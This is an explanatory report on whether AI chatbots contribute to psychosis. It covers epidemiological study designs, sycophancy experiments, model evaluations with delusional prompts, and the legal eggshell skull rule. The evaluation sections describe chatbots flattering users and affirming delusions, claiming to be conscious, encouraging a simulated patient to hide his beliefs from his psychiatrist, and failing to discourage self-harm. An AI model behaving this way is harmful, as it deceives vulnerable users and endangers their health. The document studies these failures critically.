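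On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users who had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend or partner protested. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours and restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users chose it each day by then.

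Researchers usually analyse a sudden change like this with an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the weeks before it and another to the weeks after:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 A_t + \beta_3 (t - T) A_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of crises in week $t$, $T$ is the week of the change, and $A_t$ is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the existing trend, $\beta_2$ is any sudden jump, and $\beta_3$ is any change in the slope. Steady growth in the number of users goes into $\beta_1$, so it doesn't look like an effect of the new model. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) uses this method on posts in a forum for people with AI partners, with the release of GPT-5 as the interruption. Nobody appears to have used it on hospital admissions.

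April's update would be a poor test because it lasted only days and OpenAI also introduced memory across chats that month. The switch in August was sudden and permanent for people who didn't pay. But press coverage of "AI psychosis" was growing at the same time, which could have raised the number of recorded cases even if real cases fell.

Paying subscribers could serve as a control group for free users when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, since they read the same news but could go back to GPT-4o. Suppose the yearly rate of first episodes fell from 30 to 26 per 100,000 among free users and from 34 to 33 among subscribers. The switch would then have prevented an estimated 3 first episodes per 100,000 free users, the difference between the two declines. That estimate would be too low, because most subscribers probably moved to GPT-5 as well. Comparing only the subscribers who went back with those who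 didn't would reintroduce self-selection, since people who chose to go back may already have had a different risk.

Removing a model can also do harm. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied 30 occasions when a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, including the removal of GPT-4o and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking in the relevant Reddit forums rose immediately, and several kinds of distress rose more when the change cut users off from the relationship more completely. If crises increased after GPT-4o was removed, the cause might therefore be its loss, and the increase would be weak evidence about whether the model had been harmful while it was available.

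The size of that reaction is uncertain. Except where users lost access completely, Do and colleagues included a change only if news coverage or other records showed that users had reacted badly to it, so they were likely to find distress in the posts. They also measured the language of a forum, where unhappy people may suddenly post more and contented people less.

A model's name may not show which chatbot behaviour users were exposed to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two sets of tests run about two months apart and finds that GPT-5's balance of good and bad behaviour reversed, while GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same. The tests used OpenAI's developer interface, so ChatGPT may not have changed in the same way. But a study that treats "GPT-5" as a single exposure could be averaging over quite different chatbots.

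### Do the dates point to GPT-4o?

Two sets of dates seem to implicate GPT-4o. Of the 185 accounts from the Human Line Project, 86 included the month the harm began, and most of those months fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that the sycophantic update and memory across chats both arrived in April, but add that growing use might explain the pattern. After GPT-4o's release, doctors at Vanderbilt recorded 24 of the 28 cases of psychosis that chatbot use had worsened.

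The update alone is unlikely to explain the first cluster, which lasted six months, while the update lasted only a few days. Memory and the ordinary version of GPT-4o were available for longer, but the cluster may instead reflect when the Human Line Project collected these accounts through its form, between August 2025 and February 2026. If harm began at a steady rate throughout, and people filled in the form two to six months after the harm began, 83% of the reported onsets would still fall between April and September 2025. People harmed in 2024 would mostly have been ready to report before the form opened, and people harmed in 2026 after it closed. The actual delays are unknown, but among the 84 accounts that gave a duration, the median length of symptoms was four months.

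Growth in use accounts for the Vanderbilt dates almost as well. The records cover 40.5 months, of which the first 17.5 came before GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million the next February, close to a straight line from zero in December 2022. If use grew along that line, the share that came after GPT-4o's release was

$$1 - \left(\frac{17.5}{40.5}\right)^2 \approx 81\%$$

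and 81% of 28 is about 23. The observed number was 24, even though doctors had probably become more likely to write chatbots down as well. The 24 cases also include some that doctors may have recorded after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and ChatGPT appears by name in only 15 of the full 28. Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish causation, and their dates hardly distinguish between a harmful GPT-4o and a growing number of users.

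The same caution applies to the chat logs of 19 people harmed by chatbots. Futurism reports that the vast majority came from GPT-4o users, but GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model before GPT-5, so most heavy users in that period would have been using it anyway.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that GPT-4o changed something. It analyses 137,154 posts from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or growing attached to it began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Dai and colleagues calculate that monitoring could have detected the rise by October 2024, about half a year before the sycophantic update brought the model's behaviour to wide public attention. The rise therefore began too early to be explained by press coverage of that update, and because it is a rise in the share of posts,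 growth in the forum wouldn't produce it either.

However, their method could only place a change of trend at one of twelve model releases, so a rise with some other cause would still have appeared to follow a release. Any new model also attracts attention. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) finds that posts linking chatbots with mental health surged around releases by Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. Becoming attached to a chatbot is also very different from becoming psychotic. The posts make it plausible that GPT-4o drew more people into the kind of use that worries psychiatrists, but they don't show how many became ill.

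### Staggered launches, outages and A/B tests

Natural experiments are more convincing when the change reaches different people at different times. Suppose a company turned on its chatbot's memory feature in one group of countries in April and in another in July. If first episodes rose in April only in the first group and in July only in the second, a season or a news story would be an unlikely cause. Researchers with national health registers, such as those in the Nordic countries, could do this analysis without seeing any conversations. The company would have to publish exactly when each feature reached each country, and the effect would have to be large enough to show up in national figures.

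An outage affects all of a chatbot's users at once, and they don't choose it, so a researcher could compare psychiatric emergency arrivals on the night after a long outage with arrivals on the same weekday in other weeks. This would detect only effects that appear or disappear within hours, and users might switch to a rival chatbot or become distressed because theirs was unavailable. Outages are probably more useful for checking whether chatbots keep people awake than for studying psychosis.

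The best evidence would come from A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen users a different version of the chatbot and compares the results. Technology companies routinely use these tests to see which version people prefer. Random assignment puts lonely users and users with early symptoms in both groups in about equal proportions. This removes both confounding and reverse causation, which matching cannot do.

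Only a very large company could run such a test for first episodes. With four weeks of follow-up, detecting a relative risk of 1.5 would take about 7.5 million users, and detecting 1.1 would take about 160 million. ChatGPT has enough users for either, but OpenAI would need users' consent to link their accounts to medical records, which would leave far fewer people in the test.

The company could instead count users whose messages show signs of psychosis or mania, which are much more common than first episodes. False positives would make the difference between versions look smaller: with the invented error rates used above, a version that raised the true number by half would raise the number of flagged users by only 13%. Detecting that increase would take about 2.8 million users for one week, which is less than half a percent of ChatGPT's users. The analysts would have to screen the same number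 of messages from each person so that longer conversations don't inflate the count.

An A/B test would miss harm that all versions cause equally. It would also be unethical if the company believed one version was dangerous. But companies already release most updates without knowing their effect on mental health. Giving an update to a random half of users a month before the rest would expose people only to a version they were about to get anyway. Regulators could require companies to do this for changes to personality or memory, and to let outside researchers choose in advance which outcomes to measure. If OpenAI tried the April 2025 update on a random group before its release, it may already have some of this data.

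## Experiments on people and on chatbots

A company can randomly assign versions of its chatbot to millions of users. Outside researchers have had to work with hundreds or thousands of volunteers and measure outcomes much milder than psychosis, such as how sure people are that they are right. They also test chatbots without users by sending the sort of message a psychotic person might write and grading the reply.

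### Eight rounds with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or was planning to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

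They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On a seven-point scale, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26) and 0.49 points less willing to make amends (0.22 to 0.75). They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

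Loneliness and early illness can't explain these differences, because people were assigned to chatbots at random. But the experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the 1.03 points may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people less sure of themselves. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a design that can separate the effects of approval and disapproval, with a control group, a baseline chatbot and a more sycophantic one.

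Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, since none of the personal traits they measured reliably changed the effect. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots influence only vulnerable people. It is weaker evidence about psychosis, because healthy people often overrate their side of a quarrel. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), explains that the researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

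*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment a little more relevant to delusions. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to a chatbot. Those who talked to a popular chatbot with its default behaviour became more confident but got no closer to the truth, and much the same happened to those shown only evidence that fitted their guess.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen to someone who reasons well. Suppose a man thinks there is about a 1% chance that his neighbours are watching him, which is odds of 1 to 100. A chatbot helps him list ten observations that fit the idea and leaves out those that don't. If he treats each one as twice as likely if the neighbours are watching, his odds become

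$$\frac{1}{100} \times 2^{10} \approx 10,$$

or a probability of about 91%. Every observation could be true, and his only mistake is to treat a selected list as a fair sample. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a formal model of such spirals and considers a chatbot that may state only facts but still aims to please. Preventing a chatbot from making things up would not be enough to protect this man.

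These studies make a mechanism plausible, but confidence in a wrong guess is not a delusion. Most participants would presumably give up their guess if someone showed them the rule, whereas a delusion is by definition held despite conflicting evidence.

### Three or four weeks of assigned use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a text chatbot or one of two voice chatbots, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. According to its companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the main outcomes were loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use.

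By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone had a chatbot, so holidays or the season could account for both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The coefficient was largest for dependence (0.10, against 0.03 for loneliness). But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so those who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more as a result.

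*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. The trial found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one and two weeks, the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others. Ten minutes a day is far less than the nights of conversation in the case reports.

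Researchers testing therapy chatbots recruit people who are already unwell but have seldom looked for harm. Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues (2020) reviewed 12 studies of mental health chatbots and found that only two had assessed safety. Heinz and colleagues (2025) later tested Therabot, a generative chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Symptoms improved more over four weeks with Therabot than on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. Without that monitoring, many of these events would probably have gone unrecorded. The trial excluded people with active psychosis or mania, so it can't show how Therabot would affect them.

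### No crises among 1,000 people

Suppose that a trial gives 1,000 people a chatbot and none of them becomes psychotic. If each person's risk during the trial is $p$, the probability of seeing no cases among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. The largest risk still reasonably compatible with that result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

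If no participant in a study has an episode, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk at about three divided by the number of participants. With 1,000 participants, the limit is 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000. That is about 11 times the pooled rate of 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 people a year.

At the pooled rate, only about 2 in 100,000 people would have a first episode during a four-week trial, so an upper limit of 300 in 100,000 is about 150 times the normal risk. Even if the chatbot multiplied the risk by 20, there would be no cases in about two out of three such trials of 1,000 people.

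The rule also holds only if researchers would have noticed any case. Someone who becomes suspicious and sleepless may stop answering emails and be recorded as a dropout. If 50 of the 1,000 participants disappear, researchers know only that there were no cases among the other 950. They should therefore try to find out what happened to everyone who leaves, ideally from medical records.

Trials can compare common outcomes much more easily, as the EAGLES trial of varenicline did. A chatbot trial could measure lost sleep, suspicious thoughts or how strongly people hold an unusual belief. It would need only about 350 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in strength of belief.

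### Whom researchers may expose

People with early signs of psychosis would be the most informative participants, but a psychiatrist who suspects that flattery worsens delusions can't ethically assign them a flattering chatbot. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) calls such exposure "ethically fraught" and suggests studying existing chat logs, or testing how a chatbot's memory or personality affects trust and belief in people without psychiatric illness. Experiments on people without psychiatric illness are safer, but the results may not apply to people who are becoming psychotic.

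A better option might be to recruit high-risk people who already use a chatbot heavily and randomly assign half of them to a less sycophantic version. The others would keep the one they have, so the trial would not make anyone's chatbot more sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives some reason to expect a benefit. It gave novices either a high- or a low-sycophancy chatbot for problem-solving tasks, and the low-sycophancy chatbot shifted more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones.

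Some people in a trial would probably leave the less agreeable chatbot and go back to their old one, since Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that endorsed them. The researchers would still have to analyse everyone in their assigned group, because those who stay with a less agreeable chatbot may be the healthiest. Losing the old version could also distress someone attached to it, so a clinician should see participants regularly.

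Another problem is that monitoring may prevent the crises the trial is meant to count. If staff read that a participant plans to stop his medication because a chatbot encouraged him, they have to step in. A trial with good safeguards will therefore tend to underestimate the harm chatbots do to people whom nobody is watching. It would still be worth running, since even a modest effect on conviction or sleep in high-risk people would be better evidence than any experiment on healthy volunteers.

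### Sending psychotic messages to ChatGPT

Testing chatbots puts no patient at risk. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might plausibly send. The messages were based on a standard interview for psychosis risk and covered delusional ideas, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised communication. Each had a control of similar length and structure but without psychotic content.

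On 28 and 29 August 2025, the researchers sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT, which gave 474 responses. Two clinicians rated each response as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written it. When their ratings differed by one step, the researchers used the one more favourable to ChatGPT, according to the study's published dataset, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2025).

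| ChatGPT version | Odds ratio for a worse rating, psychotic against control messages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Free version | 43.4 | 18.4–112.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2 | 6.1–37.2 |
| GPT-5 Auto (paid) | 9.1 | 4.2–21.0 |

These figures come from analysing each version separately. A joint analysis of all three gave 25.8 for the free version and 8.5 for GPT-5 Auto. This is why Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports a 43-fold increase while other coverage reports 26-fold.

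*ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) misreads an odds ratio of 26 as a ratio of probabilities, as does the researchers' own summary. If, for example, 5% of control messages got a poor response, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that 58% of psychotic messages did, which is less than 12 times the control rate. The study compared messages, not people, so the ratio is also not a relative risk of psychosis. Chatbots answer most everyday questions well, so even a modest rate of bad answers to psychotic messages would produce a large ratio.

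Grandiose and disorganised messages got inappropriate responses more often than delusional ones. The result for grandiosity fits the case reports, in which grandiose delusions are the most common kind, but it came from an exploratory analysis with only 15 or 16 messages of each type.

The free version's poor result also matters for population studies. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a summary of the study, notes that people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the economically disadvantaged. They may also be less likely to pay for a subscription. Income would then confound any comparison of crises between free users and subscribers.

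### What a long conversation changes

Shen and colleagues tested single messages, while the published cases involved weeks of conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that tests of single messages can't detect a gradual decline, in which every reply looks harmless but the conversation as a whole shows someone becoming psychotic.

Nicholls and colleagues tested five models with the same conversation history. To create it, one of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 in which Lee came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. Each model received 12 test messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. It received four more messages with the full history only. In one message Lee said he was stopping his psychiatric medication, and in another he proposed cutting off his family.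 Human raters scored each response from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as accepting a delusion or adding to it, and on safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Risk, average | Safety, average |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

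GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. It told Lee that it had no consciousness when it had no history, but claimed to be an emergent mind when it had the full history. With half the history, it supported keeping his beliefs from his psychiatrist, which could prolong an illness regardless of its cause. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer with more history, apparently because the history made Lee's condition easier to recognise.

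The results come from one invented patient and, with few exceptions, one response per message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* also criticises the study for using a loosely controlled script and for not making AI itself part of the delusion. The second criticism is only partly fair, because by the end of the conversation the chatbot had taken the name "Anima" and claimed to be conscious.

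*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. The researchers took 589 excerpts, most of them no longer than 20 messages, from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. At each of the user's messages, they gave a model everything up to that point and asked it for the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 16 behaviours, grouped into categories.

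| Source of the replies | Delusion-related behaviour | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |

The fall from 86.2% to 15.6% exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, did much better when it answered the same messages again. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% measures the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 more fairly. But the original chatbots may have had memory or hidden instructions that the test lacked, so the scores for all the models could be too low.

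Newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic affinity, in 27.0% of its replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A single safety score would hide the mixed results of the small Qwen3.5-9B, which had one of the lowest rates of delusion-related behaviour, about 13%, but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

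Longer histories generally made the replies worse. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusion-related behaviour with more history. By contrast, Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 became safer. Perhaps Lee's story made his illness unusually obvious, whereas the extra messages in a real log include much ordinary conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests.

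### Invented users and real logs

A common objection to such tests is that an invented user isn't ill. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early set of 16 simulated scenarios, scripts the user's first delusional ideas for turns 4 to 6 and firmer beliefs for turns 7 to 9. A real person might lose interest at turn 5 or call a relative. Someone with psychosis may also write in ways that neither a researcher nor a language model would produce.

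The objection is strong if the aim is to predict what happens to the user, but much weaker if it is to measure the chatbot's behaviour. Advice to hide symptoms from a psychiatrist is bad whether the user is real or invented. The tests on invented and real users also gave broadly similar results. Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o did badly in both, and later OpenAI models did much better. If Lee were simply an unrealistic patient, we wouldn't expect the same pattern in conversations with 18 people who had come to harm.

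Real logs have a different weakness. In *DelusionEval*, the user's next message is always the one they originally sent to another chatbot, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have calmed them. A simulated user can respond to the chatbot being tested. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) had a model play people with delusions and compared ordinary chatbots with ones that first had to identify the user's delusional beliefs. In one example, a simulated former teacher planned to take her mother out of a medical facility against medical advice, and the chatbot that had identified her delusion responded more safely. But a language model wrote her replies, so they are weak evidence of how a real person would respond.

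*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined how users react to chatbots in real conversations. It fitted two statistical models to logs in which 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. One model allowed the user and the chatbot to influence each other, while the other left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The two-way model fitted far better (likelihood ratio statistic of about 2,990). A user's delusional messages therefore tended to follow the chatbot's in a way that the user's own earlier messages did not fully predict.

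This is the best evidence so far that chatbots contributed to the delusions in these conversations, but nobody assigned the chatbots' replies at random. A user who was getting worse for other reasons might have prompted more delusional replies and then written more delusional messages anyway.

### Using test scores as a dose

Researchers could calculate each person's dose of delusion-related chatbot behaviour by multiplying their hours of use by the score of the version they used. Early illness can increase the hours but not the score, which comes from tests that don't involve that person. On *DelusionEval*'s measure, someone who spent 20 hours a week with GPT-4o and then 20 with GPT-5.4 would go from a weekly dose of about 10 to about 3. If a company replaced one version with the other for everyone and crises fell along with the dose, early illness would be an unlikely explanation.

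Researchers have barely begun to link chatbots' test results to individual patients. Bergson and colleagues set the dates of Vanderbilt's cases beside GPT-4o's poor results in simulated conversations, but they did not estimate each patient's exposure, which would have required knowing which version the patient had used and for how long.

Sycophancy scores may not be the best choice for the dose. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion and found that the two did not reliably go together. Some of the most harmful replies contained no flattery but took the simulation for granted. A chatbot could therefore become less flattering without becoming safer for someone with a delusion. The scores also need to come from the product people use. Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT's website, but the other two teams used developer interfaces. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*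 compares the website with the developer interface because the same model can behave differently in each.

Researchers could not calculate the number of crises from even an accurate score. A rate of 15.6% describes replies to excerpts from the conversations of people who had come to harm, not replies to ordinary users, and nobody knows how many bad replies it takes to make someone ill. Researchers can use the score only to rank chatbot versions, and they have to count crises from hospital records.

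The ranking affects how to interpret the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. Shen and colleagues tested both versions three weeks later and found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and the paid version of GPT-5, while the free version did worse than the paid one. GPT-5 also helped to build Lee's simulation that September. If GPT-5 was no safer for people with delusions, the switch would not have reduced hospital admissions, even if GPT-4o had been causing crises. The arrival of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 may be a better test because it brought a much larger improvement in scores.

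## The legal rule that a victim's vulnerability is no excuse

Many people who sue over a psychiatric crisis will have a psychiatric history, and the defendant's lawyers will bring it up. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 86% had already had outpatient treatment. The eggshell skull rule limits how much such a history can help the defendant. It is part of tort law, which lets an injured person (the plaintiff) claim money (damages) from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Under the rule, a wrongdoer must pay for the full harm caused, even if a less vulnerable person would have suffered less harm or none.

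### A kick, a runaway van and a burned lip

In February 1889, an 11-year-old boy in a Waukesha, Wisconsin, schoolroom kicked a 14-year-old classmate just below the knee. The older boy had hurt the same leg in January, and after the kick the bone became badly diseased. The defence argued that the disease was already active, so the kick had at most moved it and perhaps hastened it. The jury found that the bone had been healthy and that the kick had set off the disease. It set damages at $2,500, although it also found that the younger boy had meant no harm.

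In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a wrongdoer is liable for every injury directly caused by the wrongful act, whether or not he could have foreseen it. The court still ordered a new trial because of an error in the expert evidence about what had caused the plaintiff's disease.

The skull in the rule's name comes from English cases. In *Dulieu v. White* (1901), a horse-drawn van burst into a pub and terrified the pregnant woman working behind the bar, who fell ill and gave birth prematurely. The van never touched her, but the court let her claim proceed because she had feared for her own safety. One of the judges remarked that a careless person cannot defeat a claim by pointing out that the victim had an unusually thin skull or weak heart. In 1939 another judge, quoted in Omeri's *The eggshell skull rule extended to ‘cracked skulls’*, said that negligent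 people must put up with a victim's "idiosyncrasies", including those that make harm more likely as well as those that make it worse.

In 1961, a court in London cast doubt on the rule by deciding in *The Wagon Mound* that negligent people are liable only for kinds of damage they could have foreseen. In *Smith v. Leech Brain* (1962), a judge had to decide whether the rule survived. A spatter of molten zinc had burned a factory worker's lip, and the burn set off a cancer to which he was already predisposed. He died three years later. His employer could have foreseen a burn but not a cancer. The judge still held the employer liable for the death, because *The Wagon Mound* required only the type of injury to be foreseeable, not its extent. He reduced the widow's damages because her husband might have developed cancer without the burn.

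### Page v. Smith and the "eggshell personality"

The more relevant precedent for chatbots involves a psychiatric injury with no physical one. In July 1987 a driver named Smith turned across the path of a teacher named Page, and their cars collided at about 30 miles an hour. Page wasn't physically hurt. He had been recovering from a bout of chronic fatigue syndrome and hoped to be back at work in two months, but he relapsed and never taught again. The trial judge awarded him £162,153. The Court of Appeal overturned the award because nobody could have foreseen that such a crash would cause a psychiatric illness in a person of normal fortitude.

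In *Page v. Smith* (1995), the House of Lords ruled for Page by three votes to two. The majority held that Smith should have foreseen some personal injury, physical or psychiatric, and that it did not matter that Page was, in one judge's words, "an eggshell personality". But instead of awarding damages, they sent the case back to the Court of Appeal to decide whether the crash had caused the relapse at all. One judge there had already doubted that it had, but the court eventually accepted that it did.

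The dissenting judges thought the majority had gone too far. One imagined a driver who gently bumps a parked car while manoeuvring into a tight space, and a woman inside it who is "prone to hysteria" and falls ill. He said common sense was against compensating her. Tan (1995), in *Nervous Shock to Primary Victims*, agreed with the dissent and proposed treating a "thin personality" differently from a thin skull. People can suffer shock from what they see or hear, so one careless act can shock far more people than it can physically injure. Lord Lloyd, for the majority, thought the line between physical and psychiatric injury was already artificial and likely to look more so as medicine advanced.

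Courts elsewhere have mostly sided with the dissent. *The Page v. Smith Saga* (Bailey and Nolan, 2010) reports that Australia expressly rejected the decision and that no other common law jurisdiction outside the United Kingdom had accepted it. Even in England, the decision would probably not help a chatbot user. The majority's reasoning covers people whom the defendant put in physical danger, which is hard to say of someone typing to a chatbot. Such a user would normally have to show that psychiatric harm was foreseeable in a person of ordinary fortitude.

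Courts generally don't let defendants assume normal fortitude in someone they know to be fragile, so a company that knew about a particular user's weakness has a weaker defense. Unlike a driver who hits a stranger's car, a chatbot company may hold months of messages in which the victim describes two earlier manic episodes. A court would still have to decide whether storing a message amounts to knowing what is in it.

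### What California juries hear

In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, judges read standard instructions to juries in civil trials. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025) sets out the eggshell skull rule. Jurors must award full compensation for the harm the defendant's wrongful conduct caused, even if the plaintiff was easier to injure than a normally healthy person, and even if such a person would not have suffered a similar injury.

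Instruction 3927, as reproduced in Advocate Magazine (2017), allows no compensation for any physical or emotional condition that the plaintiff had before the defendant's conduct. But if that conduct made the condition worse, the jury must award compensation for the effect on it.

Under the two instructions, jurors could not deny damages to a man with schizophrenia who had been stable for years merely because flattery does not affect most users. They also could not make the company pay for the schizophrenia itself. Because instruction 3927 includes the words "or emotional", he would also avoid most of the English argument over thin personalities.

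### Three defences that sound alike

A psychiatric history can support at least two quite different arguments for the defence, and a third often accompanies them.

| The defence argues | What it disputes | Closest idea in epidemiology | Does the eggshell skull rule bar it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy user would not have been harmed | Whether a fragile victim deserves full compensation | Effect modification | Yes |
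| This person would have had the crisis anyway | Cause | Confounding | No |
| Nobody could have foreseen any harm of this kind | Duty or remoteness | None | No |

A company that makes the argument about healthy users accepts that its chatbot did harm and objects only that the person harmed was unusually vulnerable. In epidemiological terms, vulnerability modified the effect. In the first section's invented example, heavy use doubled the yearly risk of a first episode in vulnerable people from 1,000 to 2,000 per 100,000. The extra thousand would not have fallen ill without the chatbot, and under the rule the company can't use their vulnerability as an excuse.

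A company that argues the crisis would have happened anyway is denying that it caused harm. That denial was true in the other invented example, where chatbots were harmless but attracted vulnerable people. A company can also make this defence by claiming reverse causation, arguing that all-night chatting was the first sign of mania. The eggshell skull rule doesn't defeat either argument, because it applies only to harm the defendant caused.

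The analogy with confounding is loose, because confounding distorts a comparison between groups, while a court decides about one person. Even if heavy use doubles the risk, 1,000 of the 2,000 vulnerable people who fall ill would have done so without the chatbot, and the company could truthfully say so in their cases. The next section discusses how a court might tell whether a plaintiff is one of them.

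Lawyers can shift from one argument to the other. A lawyer who says "She had been in hospital twice before" may mean that a less vulnerable woman would have coped, which is irrelevant, or that she was due for another episode, which may be decisive. A judge or juror can tell which by asking what the lawyer thinks would have happened to her in those months without the chatbot.

Foreseeability concerns what the defendant should have expected. A court may consider it when deciding whether the company had a duty to take care to prevent this sort of harm, or whether the harm was too remote from the wrong. Epidemiology has no such test, because a product can cause an illness that nobody expected. The defence that a harm was unforeseeable is getting weaker for chatbot companies. Østergaard published his warning about delusions in August 2023, and in October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate of how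 many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company could therefore use this defence much more easily for a crisis in early 2023 than for one in 2026.

### Rare reactions to ordinary products

A plaintiff must prove a wrong before invoking the eggshell skull rule. In a negligence claim, that means proving that the company was careless. In a product liability claim, it means proving a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. George (2016), a plaintiffs' lawyer, reminds colleagues in *The eggshell plaintiff* that a fragile client must also show that the defendant's conduct was at least a substantial factor in the harm.

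Vulnerability matters at this earlier stage too, and here it can count against the plaintiff. If one person in ten million reacts badly to a shampoo, most American courts would not call the shampoo defective, and that person would lose, however vulnerable he is. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts follow, requires a warning about an allergic reaction when a substantial number of people are susceptible to it, but sets no percentage. The plaintiff usually has to show that others share the susceptibility, and a court may accept a smaller number when the harm is more severe. The maker must also have known of the danger or had reason to know.

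Canada's highest court reached a similar result by asking whether the injury was foreseeable. A man named Mustapha saw a fly in a bottle of water and developed a serious psychiatric illness. Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada Denies Recovery in Fly in the Bottle Case* explains that he lost because experts agreed that his reaction was "highly unusual" and "very individual". The eggshell skull rule did not help him, because it applies only if some injury is foreseeable.

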